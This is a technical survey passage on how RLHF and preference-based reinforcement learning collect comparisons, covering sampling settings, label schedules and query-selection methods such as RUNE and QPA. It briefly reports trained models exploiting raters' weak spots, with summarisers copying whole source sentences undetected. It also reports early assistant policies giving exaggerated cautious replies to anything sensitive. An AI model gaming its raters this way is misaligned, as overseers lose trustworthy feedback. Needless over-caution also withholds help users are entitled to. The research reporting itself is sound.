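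One method asks GPT-4 which of two images from the environment is more interesting, and trains a reward model on its answers. The agent is then rewarded for reaching interesting states and states where it is uncertain what will happen next, with more weight on uncertainty once it has reached something interesting. In a simulated desk and a dungeon game, this led to more interaction with objects. But GPT-4 can only compare images that have already been collected, and these came from an earlier stage of exploration driven by uncertainty alone, which lasted 500,000 steps in the game and a million at the desk. If the robot never opens the drawer during that stage, GPT-4 has no image of an open drawer to rank highly.

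### How sampling settings limit a language model's first responses

Fine-tuning a language model on human-written answers avoids most of the cold-start problem, but the first pool of responses is still limited to what the model writes under the chosen sampling settings. The model writes one token at a time, drawing each from a list of probabilities for the next token. The temperature $T$ changes these probabilities by raising each to the power $1/T$ and rescaling them to sum to one. The table shows the effect on three tokens with probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%. It also shows how often two 20-token responses would be identical if every position had the same three probabilities.

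| Temperature | Likeliest token | Second | Third | Two responses identical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% | 1% | 0.01% | 67% |
| 1 | 90% | 9% | 1% | 2% |
| 1.5 | 79% | 17% | 4% | 0.02% |

Identical responses give a rater nothing to compare. *LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization* (2025) reports that repeated samples from each model tested were mostly the same below a certain temperature, which differed between models. *InCo-DPO* (2025) found that raising the temperature hardly changed the average reward of the responses but widened the gap between the preferred and rejected ones. The drawback was that the responses contained more tokens that the policy would not normally choose.

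But more variety is not always better. *LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization* found that lowering the sampling temperature to about 0.9 helped a two-billion-parameter Gemma model, because the rejected responses came closer in quality to the preferred ones and gave the model finer distinctions to learn from. At lower temperatures, the two became indistinguishable and training got worse.

Top-K sampling rules out some responses entirely. At each step, the model chooses only among the $K$ most likely tokens, in proportion to their probabilities. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) uses $K=5$ to write responses for comparison and $K=1$ for evaluation, which always picks the most likely token and so gives the same response every time. Five choices at each of 100 steps still allow about $8\times10^{69}$ different responses, but whole kinds of response can be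 missing. For example, if every poem the model might write opens with a token ranked sixth or lower, no poem can ever appear. The probability ratio that measures coverage is then infinite for a policy that writes poems.

Sampling more candidates per prompt also helps, but it can't undo that exclusion. Asghari and colleagues sample 16. For a prompt about the sentiment of a remark on drinking water, these included "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing, and "Neutral.", which gives a rater something to decide. Rarer kinds of response need many more samples. If 0.1% of a model's responses are in verse, the chance that a pool contains any is 1.6% with 16 samples and 10% with 100. Even a pool of 1,000 contains none more than a third of the time.

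People can't read 1,000 answers to each prompt, so large pools need an automatic filter. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) scores $n$ responses with a reward model, then uses the highest-scoring one as the preferred response and the lowest-scoring of five as the rejected one. It reports better policies as $n$ grows. This method requires an existing reward model, and if that model scores a good response too low, the response may never become the preferred one.

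### Starting from imperfect reward models

A new project may lack its own reward model but have several roughly relevant ones, such as a model trained for another language or a formula that measures overlap with human-written summaries. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes collecting the first comparisons from policies that do well on these models, without needing to know in advance which model is best.

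Their argument depends on the KL penalty. Without it, a policy can be nearly optimal and still useless for exploration: if two responses have rewards of 1 and 0.99, a policy that always writes the second loses only 0.01 but never produces the first. The penalty makes the best policy spread its probability over several responses, and another policy can't score almost as well while neglecting the ones that the best policy writes often. Let $J$ be the training objective including the penalty, $\pi^*$ the best policy, and $C$ the average of $\pi^*/\pi$ over the responses that $\pi^*$ writes. For rewards between 0 and $R$, they prove that

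$$C \le 1 + \kappa\,\frac{J(\pi^*)-J(\pi)}{\beta},$$

where $\kappa$ grows roughly as $e^{2R/\beta}$. A policy with a small shortfall therefore covers the best policy well, and choosing the source with the highest value also helps exploration.

How small the shortfall must be depends heavily on $\beta$. With $R=1$ and $\beta=1$, $\kappa$ is 9.3, and a policy with a shortfall of 0.1 has a $C$ of at most 1.9. At $\beta=0.1$, the same shortfall gives a bound of about 490 million. Every policy the theorem covers already satisfies that bound, since each stays within a factor of $e^{R/\beta}$ of the reference policy, so the bound adds no information. The principle may still be a good rule of thumb at the values of $\beta$ used in practice, but the theorem doesn't establish it for those values.

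The theoretical algorithm, Transfer Policy Optimization, spends a fixed share of its rounds on an ordinary online exploration method. In the other rounds it chooses a policy to collect comparisons from:

1. It estimates how well the best policy for each borrowed reward model would do on the true objective, using the labels so far, and adds a bonus that shrinks each time it uses that policy.
2. It fits one further policy to all the labels collected so far and takes a deliberately low estimate of its value.
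3. It generates a response from whichever policy has the highest estimate, and a rater compares it with one from the reference policy.

The policy in step 2 keeps improving as labels arrive, while the borrowed policies stay as flawed as their reward models, so it eventually replaces them. Regret then grows with the square root of the number of rounds, without the usual extra factor for the complexity of the set of policies.

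Estimating these values takes too much computation for large language models, so the practical version uses win rates. It favours the source whose responses most often beat those of the current policy, still tries the others occasionally, and returns to the current policy when no source does better. The supporting proof shows that a policy that rarely beats a nearly optimal one must cover the best policy poorly, but a high win rate doesn't guarantee good coverage.

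Huang and colleagues tested this version on summaries of news articles. The policy was T5-small, which has 80 million parameters, and a reward model based on the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 stood in for human raters. The four imperfect sources were two measures of similarity to human-written summaries, ROUGE and BERTScore, and the probabilities that two larger T5 models gave to each summary. They trained the policy with DPO for three rounds of 10,000 prompts. The table gives the trained policy's win rate against three alternatives, averaged over three runs.

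| Round | Against no borrowed models | Against ROUGE only (the worst source) | Against T5-large only (the best source) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.1% | 53.1% | 49.5% |
| 2 | 53.3% | 54.5% | 49.1% |
| 3 | 54.0% | 53.3% | 50.6% |

Using borrowed models gives a real but small gain over using none, with a margin of error of 1.2 points in the last round. The method also did about as well as relying on the best source from the beginning, without requiring anyone to identify that source in advance. By the third round, it had mostly returned to ordinary online training.

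However, the experiment tests a narrower idea than the theory. Training a separate policy for each source would have taken a lot of computation, so T5-small wrote 32 summaries of each article and the chosen source picked the top four. The simulated rater scored these together with four unfiltered summaries, and the best and worst of the eight became the training pair. The borrowed models therefore changed which of T5-small's summaries entered the pool, but couldn't add a kind that T5-small never writes. Summaries written by the larger T5 models could have added new kinds, but using them directly worked less well. The researchers think this is probably because T5-small gave those summaries very low probabilities, which made them harder to learn from.

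## Collecting new comparisons as the policy changes

The first comparisons come from the policy before training. As training changes the policy, the reward model ends up scoring behaviour unlike anything in its data. A project can collect all its comparisons before training, pause training at intervals to label a new batch from the current policy, or keep labelling while the policy trains.

### Three schedules and what they cost

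Labelling everything before training is the simplest schedule. Raters work at their own pace, the reward model and the policy each train once, and engineers can debug one stage at a time. But the labels cover none of the behaviour that training produces. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review, points out that the starting model's responses mostly have low rewards. A reward model fitted to them can become miscalibrated at high rewards, which is where training pushes the policy.

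Periodic refreshes supply labels in that range, but each one needs another round of rating and training. The amount of computation also grows quickly if every round retrains on all the labels collected so far. With 200,000 labels in batches of 25,000, eight rounds process 900,000 labels in total. Halving the batch size raises the total to 1.7 million. Asghari and colleagues, whose 2026 comparison includes all three schedules, say that more frequent refreshes help more but make the computation burdensome.

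Continuous collection keeps the labels closest to the current policy. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) tried it at OpenAI with paid raters in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. Labelling, reward training and policy training ran as one interleaved system, so a bug in any of them broke the whole run. Quality control was an even bigger problem, because by the time they identified a careless rater, that person's labels might already have been used to train the reward model. They planned to collect labels in batches in future.

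Continuous updates can also be unstable. Asghari and colleagues report that earlier algorithms of this kind improved for a while and then collapsed. Returning to an older version of the policy or lowering the learning rate helped but reduced performance somewhat. Adding a small positive constant to the training signal avoided the collapse without reducing performance.

### The founding experiment

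Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons continuously for eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. They first removed hints about the goal. A robot's episode normally ends when it falls over, which reveals to the learner that falling matters, so they made episodes a fixed length. They also blanked out the score on the Atari screen.

To choose pairs of clips by how much its reward predictors disagreed, the program trained three predictors and drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it would show to raters.

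The labelling rate fell during training. After $T$ frames it was proportional to

$$\frac{T_0}{T+T_0},$$

with $T_0$ equal to two million for the robots and five million for Atari. A robot task therefore received labels at half the initial rate after two million frames and at a quarter after six million. Before any of this, raters compared clips from an untrained policy, which supplied a quarter of the labels on robot tasks and 500 labels on Atari. Christiano and colleagues wanted a usable reward model from the start, but also enough labels later to keep up as the policy reached new states.

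On Atari, "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" fitted the reward model only to the latest 3,000 labels, so that labels on new behaviour would carry enough weight. In a run with 5,500 labels, the first 2,500 had been dropped by the end, including all those on the untrained policy's behaviour. Dropping old labels keeps the reward model current, but the model can lose the ability to recognise some early behaviour as bad.

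With 700 human labels, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward in all the robot tasks. Results on Atari were more mixed. In a task with no reward function to compare against, a one-legged robot called Hopper learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour to make.

### What happened when they removed parts of the method

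For the ablations, a program labelled every pair using the true reward of the task or game. Each robot run used 700 such labels, and each Atari run about 5,500. The results are averages over five runs for the robots and three for Atari.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Collect labels only at the start | Poor performance, sometimes with bizarre behaviour |
| Choose pairs at random instead of by disagreement | Better than disagreement on some tasks |
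| Compare single frames instead of clips (robots only) | Much less learned per comparison |
| Fit numerical scores instead of comparisons | Much worse on robots; no consistent winner on Atari |

They also tried a single predictor with randomly chosen pairs, and a version with less regularisation (a restraint on overfitting).

The clearest failure of early labelling came in Pong, a table-tennis game. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it played extremely long, repetitive rallies. An untrained player loses almost every point, so its clips probably gave the reward model plenty of evidence that missing the ball is bad but very little that beating the opponent is good. Labelling more of those clips would have fixed this slowly, whereas labelling a few from the long rallies would have shown the problem directly.

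In these experiments, spreading labels over training improved results more dependably than choosing pairs by disagreement. Disagreement was measured as the variance of the predictions, which Christiano and colleagues call a crude approximation to the quantity they would like to measure, the expected value of the information in a comparison's answer. With only three predictors, the variance is also a noisy estimate.

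### Real raters and uneven labelling

On all but one of the robot tasks, human labels were between half as efficient as the program's labels and equally efficient. The exception was the task with Ant, a four-legged robot, where human labels worked clearly better than the program's. People labeling that task had instructions to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright.

In most of the Atari games, human labels worked about as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer synthetic labels. In Q\*bert, the agent trained on human labels never learned to beat the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. The exact ratios are uncertain because the human results come from single runs and one of the researchers did the rating for two of the robot tasks.

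Christiano and colleagues suggest that the shortfall on Atari may be due to labeling mistakes, inconsistency between contractors, and the uneven pace at which contractors worked. The uneven pace is a problem of exploration because the policy keeps training whether or not anyone is rating. If a contractor answers hundreds of questions in one sitting and then takes a break, most of the labels describe one brief stage of the policy and can become concentrated in narrow parts of the state space, even though the total is as planned. One contractor also departed from the usual schedule on the Hopper task, which made progress there irregular.

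The researchers estimated that the 5,000 Atari labels in this experiment cost about 36 dollars at the US minimum wage, compared with 25 dollars for computing, so they saw little to gain from reducing the number of labels further. That conclusion doesn't apply to language models, because long text takes far more time to judge.

### Early results with language models

Ziegler and colleagues compared early and continuous labelling on GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters. Raters chose the best of four texts. In the continuous runs, labels arrived fastest at the start, with three quarters of those due after the initial batch arriving in the first half of training. The system retrained the reward model 19 times during training.

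With 60,000 labels for each schedule, raters preferred the continuously trained model's summaries on 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles. (The paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit.) For continuing a story in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, 5,000 labels were enough and the schedule made no difference. Raters preferred the continuously trained model's text in 50% of comparisons for the cheerful style and 52% for the descriptive one.

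The summarisation gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain. On the Reddit data, the model trained on 60,000 labels beat the one trained on 30,000 only 40% of the time, which is hard to explain except by chance differences between training runs.

Fresh labels also don't correct a mistake that raters keep making. The continuously trained models copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% on news. Raters preferred the results even to summaries written by people, perhaps because checking for copied text is a quick way to judge accuracy. Ziegler and colleagues say continuous collection made quality control harder, and they failed to detect and penalise the copying.

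### Weekly refreshes at Anthropic

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a batched schedule on a larger scale. Crowdworkers chatted with 52-billion-parameter models and chose the more helpful of two replies at each turn. The researchers suspected that their reward model was unreliable at high scores because it had little data there. They therefore trained the best policy they could, had crowdworkers compare its replies, added the labels to the old ones, and trained a new reward model and policy.

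| Source of the replies | Helpfulness comparisons | Accuracy of the final reward model on unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 44,000 | 74% |
| Best of several replies (usually 16), chosen by an early reward model | 52,000 | 70% |
| Trained policies, replaced about weekly for five weeks | 22,000 | 67% |

Accuracy can fall as replies improve, because better replies are harder to tell apart. The final reward model gave the later batches higher average scores, so the falling accuracy is not a sign that the new data were bad.

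Crowdworkers clearly preferred the models trained with the weekly data, but those models also had about 20% more labels and better training settings. Bai and colleagues therefore ran a controlled experiment. One policy learned from the 44,000 comparisons of the starting model's replies, and another from the same number split evenly among the three sources. Crowdworkers preferred the policy that learned from all three sources.

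This is good evidence for refreshing the data, though it doesn't isolate the effect of the weekly updates. A third of the second dataset came from picking the best of several replies by the starting model, which needs no newly trained policy. Bai and colleagues also think that crowdworker quality probably improved during the project, so the later labels may have been better as well as more relevant. Even after five weeks of updates, the reward model was not fully reliable, since crowdworkers' ratings of the final policies still did not match its predictions.

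They also worried that training would make the policy's replies less varied, which would make the next batch of data less varied too. As a partial remedy, they gave crowdworkers several versions of the policy at once, taken from different points in training and from different rounds.

Collecting new comparisons in this way could not fix a gap in Bai and colleagues' data on harmful requests. Crowdworkers tried to provoke the model and, at each turn, chose the more harmful reply, which then became part of the conversation. This left little opportunity to collect good replies to harmful requests after the first turn. Early policies learned to give exaggerated answers to anything remotely sensitive, such as telling users to seek professional help at any sign of displeasure. Bai and colleagues wanted a model that would explain its objection and perhaps change the person's mind, but their comparisons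 contained almost no examples of this. They proposed having crowdworkers choose the best reply instead.

### Choosing a second policy for each round

With several versions of the policy, as in Bai and colleagues' work, a project has to choose which ones write the two responses in a pair. In *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023), the choice depends on the data the project already has. The first policy in the algorithm is the best one according to all the labels so far. The second only has to make the comparison informative, so its responses needn't be good.

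If the existing data are varied enough, the second policy can be the reference policy. The final error then depends on how well the labels determine the reward difference between the best policy and the reference policy. As the first policy improves, each new pair measures that difference more directly.

Otherwise, the algorithm looks for a second policy whose responses differ from the first policy's in the directions where the reward is most uncertain. It considers only policies whose KL divergence from the first, multiplied by $\beta$, is no larger than a measure of that uncertainty. It therefore moves further from its current best policy only when it stands to learn more.

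Xiong and colleagues prove that, when the reward is linear in $d$ known features, this second version gets within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy without any initial coverage. It needs on the order of $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons, spread over roughly $d\log d$ rounds, which is several thousand rounds for 1,000 features.

The main experiment used three rounds and the simpler version, with the reference policy as the second policy. It trained a 3-billion-parameter language model and used a 13-billion-parameter reward model as the rater. One policy learned from 77,000 comparisons collected in advance. Another learned from the same number, with 25,000 collected in advance and 52,000 over the three rounds.

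| Training data | Score from the simulated rater | Win rate against the first row, judged by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 77,000 comparisons in advance | 2.15 | – |
| The same, plus new responses labelled by a learned reward model | 2.59 | 57% |
| 25,000 in advance, 52,000 over three rounds | 2.67 | 65% |

The policy in the middle row trained on new responses in stages, but their labels came from a reward model fitted to the original 77,000 comparisons. It achieved about 85% of the improvement in score without asking the rater anything further. On prompts from a different dataset, GPT-4 preferred it to the first policy 60% of the time, against 59% for the policy with fresh labels. GPT-4 judged only 100 prompts in each case, so small differences mean little. Still, much of the benefit seems to come from training on new responses, and only part from asking the rater about them.

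The average response length also grew from 161 in the first round to 263 in the third. Longer answers may account for some of the higher score, although the policy trained only on data collected in advance gave answers nearly as long, averaging 241. In a larger experiment with a seven-billion-parameter model, the final win rate against a version of GPT-4 was 30.5%, or 24.2% after correcting for length.

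### How coverage improves from round to round

Kim and colleagues give a mathematical reason why collecting new comparisons should help even without deliberate exploration. An improved policy writes responses more like those of the best policy. Comparing these responses gives more information about the rewards that matter, which improves the next policy.

Their analysis makes several assumptions:

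- Raters follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly.
- A policy multiplies the reference policy's probabilities by the exponential of a weighted sum of $d$ known features, and some choice of weights gives the best policy.
- The best policy's responses vary in every feature direction.
- Coverage worsens in a regular way as a policy moves away from the best one.

Let $r$ be the distance between a policy's weights and the best weights, and let $C(r)$ be the worst coverage constant of any policy at most that far away. Starting from distance $r_k$, a round of DPO on $n$ new comparisons reaches a distance $r_{k+1}$ with

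$$r_{k+1}^2 \le \frac{A\,C(r_k)}{n},$$

where $A$ collects the remaining factors. A smaller distance means a smaller $C$, so the same number of labels does more in the next round.

For example, suppose $A=1$ and $C(r)=e^{2r}$, an upper bound that always holds. The policy starts at distance 3, and each round uses 100 comparisons.

| Round | Coverage constant at the start | Bound on distance at the end |
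|---|---|---|
| 1 | 403 | 2.01 |
| 2 | 56 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 4.4 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.12 |

The policy reaches 0.12 with 400 comparisons. If every comparison came from the starting policy, the coverage constant would stay at 403, and the same bound would require about 26,500 comparisons to reach 0.12. With batches of only 40, the bound after the first round is 3.2, which is worse than the starting distance, so the argument fails at the first round.

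The lower bound given earlier implies that a learner restricted to the starting policy's responses needs on the order of $C/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons to get within $\varepsilon$, where $C$ is the coverage constant at the starting distance $R$. Kim and colleagues prove that on-policy DPO needs roughly the larger of $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ and $C\log(R/\varepsilon)$. This is far fewer when $C$ is large and $\varepsilon$ is small, but it still depends on $C$ because the first batch always comes from the starting policy.

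That first batch can be enormous. In their worst case, $C$ grows as $e^R$, and $R$ is about $1/\beta$ if rewards are around one in size. The same factor makes Wu and colleagues' bound large when $\beta$ is small. Kim and colleagues note that $C$ may be far smaller in practice, but nobody can determine its value directly from a language model. The factor $A$ is also large, so the theorem helps explain a pattern but can't be used to calculate how many labels a project should buy.

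The batch of labels needed to make progress is proportional to $C(r)/r^2$, which in the example is 45 at distance 3, 7 at distance 1 and 122 at distance 0.1. This suggests collecting more labels early, while coverage is poor, and again at the end, when the policy needs precision. Christiano and colleagues reduced their labeling rate over training, which fits the advice for the early stage but not for the end.

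In the experiments, reward models supplied the labels. An eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model began with a length-corrected win rate of 32.0% against GPT-4 Turbo. Three rounds of on-policy DPO raised it to 39.8%, then 43.2%, then 45.4%, while three passes over a fixed dataset raised it to 41.3%. On Reddit summaries, a smaller model kept improving over five rounds, while one trained repeatedly on the first round's data stopped improving early and then got worse.

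These comparisons held the amount of training roughly equal, but not the number of labels, since each on-policy round added a new set. They show that collecting fresh labels works better than reusing old ones, but they don't test the theorem's claim about how many labels each approach needs. The equal-budget experiments by Ziegler, Bai, Xiong and their colleagues come closer to testing it.

Kim and colleagues also identify a problem that can arise over repeated rounds when a method measures the KL penalty from the previous round's policy instead of the original reference policy. If the reward model stays the same, each round multiplies the probabilities by another factor of $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the reward. After five rounds, the total factor is $e^{5r/\beta}$, which is equivalent to dividing $\beta$ by five. In their tests, one such method reached a win rate of 43.8% in the third round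 and fell to 42.9% by the fifth.

### Behaviour that the policy never produces

Later rounds can improve coverage only if the first round contains some useful responses. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, describes online preference training as mainly reshaping what a model already does. The exact solution of the KL-penalised problem only rescales the reference model's probabilities, so a response that starts with probability zero stays at zero in every round.

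Kang (2026) proves in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* that if a learner collects comparisons from its current policy with no exploration bonus, its total expected shortfall stays below a fixed limit, however long learning continues. The shortfall here is how much worse the reward model's top-ranked response is than the best response the reference policy can produce. The proof assumes a clear gap between the best and second-best responses, and it doesn't guarantee that the limit is small.

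As with the underrated verse earlier, the reward model is nearly as unlikely to learn about an extremely rare kind of answer as about an impossible one. If a policy gives an excellent kind of answer once in a million responses, that kind has only a 21% chance of appearing in 118,000 pairs, the number Bai and colleagues collected for helpfulness. Collecting new comparisons helps only if the policy starts to write such answers more often, perhaps because raters favor similar answers that are more common.

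On-policy collection can reach behaviour far from where it started if a series of small steps leads there and raters recognise each step as an improvement. The Hopper robot learned to do backflips this way. It didn't perform any before training, but a person could say which of two failed jumps was closer to one, and each improvement made the next possible. In Enduro, a driving game, random exploration rarely gets past another car, so the agent learned little from synthetic labels based on the game's score. Human raters tended to favour any progress towards passing, and the agent trained on their labels did better than one trained by the same algorithm on the true score.

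Where no such series exists, at least one response in the pair has to come from somewhere else. The usual ways to vary the second policy change it only a little. Xiong and colleagues mention using an earlier version of the policy, changing the sampling temperature, or taking the best of several samples. Taking the best of eight, as they did in their larger experiment, gives a policy with a KL divergence of at most 1.2 from the one that generated the samples, and it can only choose among that policy's own responses.

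Kim and colleagues propose drawing half of the comparisons from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution designed to cover every feature direction. In their theory, two rounds of collection are enough, and the number of labels needed no longer depends on how well the starting policy covers the best one. Constructing the fixed distribution requires known features and a separate calculation over the possible responses to every prompt, which is impractical for open-ended text.

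## Exploring widely or near the current policy in robot control

Comparisons that cover every kind of behaviour, as Kim and colleagues' fixed distribution would, include many behaviours that the trained policy will never use. Labels on those behaviours improve the reward model but may not improve the policy. A project with few labels therefore has to choose between a reward model that is roughly right everywhere and one that is more accurate for the behaviour the current policy produces.

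Suppose a robot has 50 kinds of movement, its current policy uses five of them, and the project can collect 100 labels, each comparing one kind of movement with standing still. Two labels for each of the 50 kinds leave a standard error of at least 1.4 in each estimated reward. Twenty labels for each of the five kinds in use lower that minimum to 0.45 but give no information about the other 45. Concentrating the labels helps if the policy can improve by choosing among movements it already makes, but not if the best movement is one of the other 45.

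Researchers have tried both exploring widely and staying near the current policy on simulated robots, some in generating behaviour and others in selecting queries. Evidence that exploring widely helps with one of these decisions doesn't show that it helps with the other.

### RUNE: a bonus for uncertain rewards

RUNE steers the robot towards movements that its reward models score differently. It trains three reward models on the same labels, starting each from different random weights, and adds a bonus to their average prediction $\bar r$:

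$$r^{\text{total}}(s_t,a_t) = \bar r(s_t,a_t) + \lambda_t\,\sigma_r(s_t,a_t), \qquad \lambda_t = \lambda_0(1-\rho)^t.$$

Here $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of the three predictions, and $\lambda_t$ sets the size of the bonus at training step $t$. The predictions should differ most where labels are scarce. The bonus encourages the robot to explore there, raters compare some of the resulting clips, and training on their labels brings the predictions into agreement. RUNE recomputes the bonus for all stored experience after each update of the reward models, so a movement loses its bonus once the predictions of its reward agree.

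The bonus is small, because predicted rewards lie between −1 and 1 and $\lambda_0$ was 0.05 in the experiments. If the models predict 0.9, 0 and −0.9, the standard deviation is about 0.7 and the bonus is about 0.04. A bonus of that size can change the robot's choice only between movements with nearly equal predicted rewards. The bonus also decays, halving about every 700, 7,000 or 70,000 steps at the three rates tried in the experiments.

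*Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* adds this bonus to PEBBLE, the method that practises before asking for labels. The main tests used six tasks from Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. As in PEBBLE's tests, an error-free program replaced human raters. The table gives the final success rates, averaged over five runs, for the smaller of two label budgets.

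| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | PEBBLE with RUNE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door Close | 500 | 80% | 100% |
| Window Close | 500 | 86% | 99% |
| Door Open | 2,000 | 90% | 100% |
| Door Unlock | 2,500 | 64% | 80% |
| Drawer Open | 5,000 | 94% | 99% |
| Sweep Into | 5,000 | 80% | 90% |

RUNE's exploration bonus raises the average success rate from PEBBLE's 82% to 95%. With twice as many labels, the average rises from 90% to 97%, so the bonus helps more when labels are scarce. Results on single tasks are weak evidence. On Door Close, for example, PEBBLE's 80% has a standard deviation of 40 points, which four perfect runs and one complete failure would give. The results across all tasks are stronger evidence, because RUNE did at least as well as PEBBLE on every task with either number of labels.

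Three other exploration bonuses also made PEBBLE learn faster. One rewarded the robot for reaching unfamiliar states, and the other two rewarded it for reaching states that a learned model of the environment predicted badly or inconsistently. Part of RUNE's gain therefore comes from exploring at all during training. RUNE learned faster than all three, which suggests that uncertainty about the reward guides exploration better than unfamiliarity does.

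RUNE's reward models were also closer to the true reward on Door Open, as measured by a distance between reward functions that doesn't require training a policy on each. The comparison used states reached by random actions, to get broad coverage, but random actions are unlikely to open a door. The result therefore supports the claim that RUNE improves the reward model in general, but it is weak evidence about accuracy in the states that a successful policy visits.

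### Why uncertain clips can be the wrong ones to label

Besides adding a bonus, RUNE chooses its pairs of clips by disagreement. B-Pref, the benchmark for preference-based robot control, lets researchers compare this rule with choosing pairs at random, by entropy or by how varied they are. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) point out in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* that the elaborate rules often do only marginally better than random choice. Christiano and colleagues had found the same in an ablation in 2017.

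Their explanation is that the most uncertain clips often show behaviour the robot rarely or no longer produces. They call this query-policy misalignment and demonstrate it with a point that starts near one corner of a square and should reach the opposite corner as fast as possible. PEBBLE trained the point with only eight labels, one per session, on clips of five steps. Clips chosen at random or by disagreement typically lay outside the area that the current policy visited. Choosing recent clips instead made learning much faster.

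With only eight labels, this is a harsh test of choosing queries by disagreement. After one label, the reward models differ mostly because of their random starting weights, so their disagreement contains little information about what the labels have left unsettled. But the same problem appeared on larger tasks. On three simulated walking and running tasks, Hu and colleagues calculated that the actions in PEBBLE's queried clips had low probabilities under the current policy. Choosing recent clips raised those probabilities and, with no other change, clearly improved the robot's performance.

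Their full method, Query-Policy Alignment (QPA), has three parts:

- It picks pairs at random from the latest trajectories, usually the last ten, where the PEBBLE setup they compared it with kept 100.
- Half of the experience used to train the Q-network comes from those same recent trajectories.
- It cuts each labelled pair into 20 pairs of slightly shorter clips, which all keep the original label.

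QPA needs only one reward model, since it doesn't measure disagreement. The table shows the true reward per episode at the end of training, averaged over five runs. The last column shows the result for the same reinforcement learning algorithm trained on the true reward.

| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | QPA | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk | 60 | 205 | 672 | 949 |
| Walker-walk | 150 | 571 | 862 | 949 |
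| Cheetah-run | 100 | 521 | 653 | 812 |
| Quadruped-walk | 1,000 | 491 | 670 | 925 |
| Humanoid-stand | 5,000 | 28 | 79 | 503 |
| Humanoid-stand | 10,000 | 385 | 467 | 503 |

The gain on Walker-walk is largest with the fewest labels. On three robot-arm tasks with 2,000 or 3,000 labels, QPA's success rates were only five to seven points above PEBBLE's, with standard deviations of up to 43 points, so those results don't establish an advantage. In a small test with 100 labels from two people, QPA also beat PEBBLE on Cheetah-run. Using people's labels also avoided a problem with the program, which had rewarded forward speed alone, even when the robot was lying down.

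### What the whole-buffer ablation tests

Hu and colleagues also tested whether QPA would benefit from some wider queries. In two variants, 20% or 50% of the pairs came from the entire store of past experience, and the rest from recent trajectories. Both variants did worse on the locomotion tasks. Hu and colleagues conclude that searching the whole store finds high-reward behaviour only by chance and uses up labels that would have guided the current policy.

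The ablation is good evidence against labelling old behaviour, but it doesn't test labels on new behaviour that the policy might adopt next. The store contains only what the robot has already done, and much of it comes from earlier, worse policies, so wider queries in this experiment mostly covered behaviour the robot no longer showed.

Very recent clips can also be too alike to be informative. QPA did not always improve when it chose clips from only the last five trajectories, and Hu and colleagues suggest this was because the clips in each pair were too similar. With 50 trajectories, it lost its advantage on Quadruped-run, which they attribute to clips from outdated policies.

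They support the method with an error bound. Let $d^\pi$ be the distribution of states and actions that the current policy $\pi$ visits. Suppose the learned reward is wrong by at most $\varepsilon$ on average over $d^\pi$, and the Q-network's estimate of the learned reward's long-run total is wrong by at most $\alpha$. Then

$$\big\lVert Q_r^\pi - \hat Q \big\rVert_{d^\pi} \le \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma} + \alpha,$$

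where $Q_r^\pi$ is the true long-run value of each action, $\hat Q$ is the network's estimate, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which reduces the weight of later rewards. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ appears because an error in each step's reward adds up over the steps that follow. With $\gamma=0.99$, an average error of 0.01 per step can become an error of 1 in the value.

The bound assumes that both errors are small where the policy goes, without proving that recent labels make them small. The proof also treats the next state as coming from the same distribution as the current one, which is a better fit for a robot walking steadily than for an arm opening a door once. More importantly, the bound concerns how well the system evaluates its present behaviour. Improving the policy requires comparing its usual actions with ones it rarely takes, which have little weight in $d^\pi$. A reward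 model could therefore satisfy the bound and still send the next update in the wrong direction.

Hu and colleagues want raters to compare what the robot has been doing lately, but they explicitly treat exploration as a separate decision and say the robot should try unfamiliar actions. QPA uses soft actor-critic, which rewards a policy for keeping its actions varied, and performance suffered when they removed that reward.

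### A fixed pool of clips

While the policy keeps changing, it is hard to tell whether choosing clips by disagreement yields uninformative clips or informative clips about the wrong behaviour. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) avoids this problem by using a fixed pool of recorded trajectories. Raters compare clips from the pool, a reward model learns from the labels, and the policy then trains on the same recordings without acting in the environment. Every query rule chooses from the same clips, and its choices can't affect what the robot does next.

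They tried two ways of estimating uncertainty. One was an ensemble. The other was dropout, which runs one network several times with random parts switched off. They combined these with two scores for a possible query. If a share $p$ of the models predicts that the first clip will win, the disagreement is $p(1-p)$. The information gain is the entropy of the models' average prediction minus the average entropy of their separate predictions, and it measures how much the answer should reveal about which model is right. Here are both scores for an ensemble of four:

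| Predicted chance that the first clip wins | Disagreement | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| 51%, 51%, 49%, 49% | 0.25 | 0.0003 bits |
| 95%, 95%, 5%, 5% | 0.25 | 0.71 bits |
| 95%, 95%, 95%, 95% | 0 | 0 |

Shin and colleagues found that disagreement in an ensemble did best overall, although information gain looks like the better measure because the models in the first row hardly differ.

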